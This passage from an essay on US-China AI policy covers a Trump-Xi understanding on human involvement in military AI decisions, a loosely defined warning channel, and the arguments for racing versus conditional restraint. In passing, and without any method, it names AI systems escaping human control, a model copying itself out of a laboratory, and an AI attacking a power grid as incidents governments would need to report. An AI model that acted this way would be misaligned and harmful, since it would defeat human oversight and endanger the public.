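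The main result on AI was an understanding about military decisions, which Bessent described on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him giving two versions: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second would allow an AI system to fire one missile at a drone without human involvement, which the first would forbid. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

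The warning channel is just as vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments haven't publicly said which incidents would count, who would staff the channel, or what would happen after an alert.

Progress has been slow partly because China and the United States differ in their concerns about AI. Chinese officials have more often stressed misinformation and chatbots that evade censorship, while the American debate is more about systems that escape human control or surpass human abilities. Jeffrey Ding, who studies AI competition between the two countries, says in News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026) that cooperation is harder without a shared view of the problem. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

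### The best case for racing, and for restraint

The best case for racing doesn't depend on the claim that autocracies have an advantage. Chinese models are only months behind, so the United States could lose its lead within a year if it paused and China didn't. No one has built a working system for verifying an AI agreement, and the Soviet germ weapons programme shows how extensively a government can violate a treaty that nobody can check. A larger lead may also make the world safer. In the two-team model with enmity at 0.5, increasing the leader's advantage from 0.1 to 0.3 halves the chance of disaster. Bessent also made a diplomatic argument for having a lead, telling CNBC in May that the two countries could talk because the United States was "in the lead" (*U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026).

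However, a lead reduces risk only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and American laboratories are also racing one another. A company that is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals but two weeks ahead of its nearest American one can spare only two weeks for safety work before losing its overall lead. Some ways of getting ahead could also increase risk by raising enmity. If tougher chip controls increased the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 and the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 50%.

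China spends a fraction as much as the United States on data centres, and its companies depend on scarce chips and nervous investors. That gives the United States some room to slow down and test its models properly before releasing them, whatever China does. If China were outspending the United States and could never be made to stop, slowing down would be close to conceding the race. The spending gap doesn't justify a long pause by one side, though, because the gap between the models is much smaller.

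Countries could design an agreement that accounts for possible cheating. If both countries limited their largest training runs but kept their chips and data centres, either could resume soon after discovering a breach. The victim would lose months, which would be painful but much less dangerous than disarming. Such a deal would require much less trust than a ban on frontier AI. Inspections would still have to detect a breach before the cheating country gained a decisive advantage, and nobody knows how long gaining that advantage would take.

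An agreement to limit training runs could be easier to reach now that investors in both countries have become more cautious, because a company gives up less by accepting a limit when it can't easily raise the money for a bigger run. Trachtenberg argues that both superpowers understood the Soviet Union's economic trouble, and that this must have affected their policies in the later Cold War. A slump in AI could similarly make an agreement more attractive, although it could also tempt each government to wait for the other to run out of money.

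On this evidence, restraint that depends on the other side's behaviour is easier to defend than either an unconditional race or a pause by one country. The warning channel would be an easy first step because neither government would have to give up any chips. The two could list the incidents that require a call, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory or attacking another country's power grid, and name the officials who must answer. Each would then learn whether the other reports bad news when nothing forces it to.
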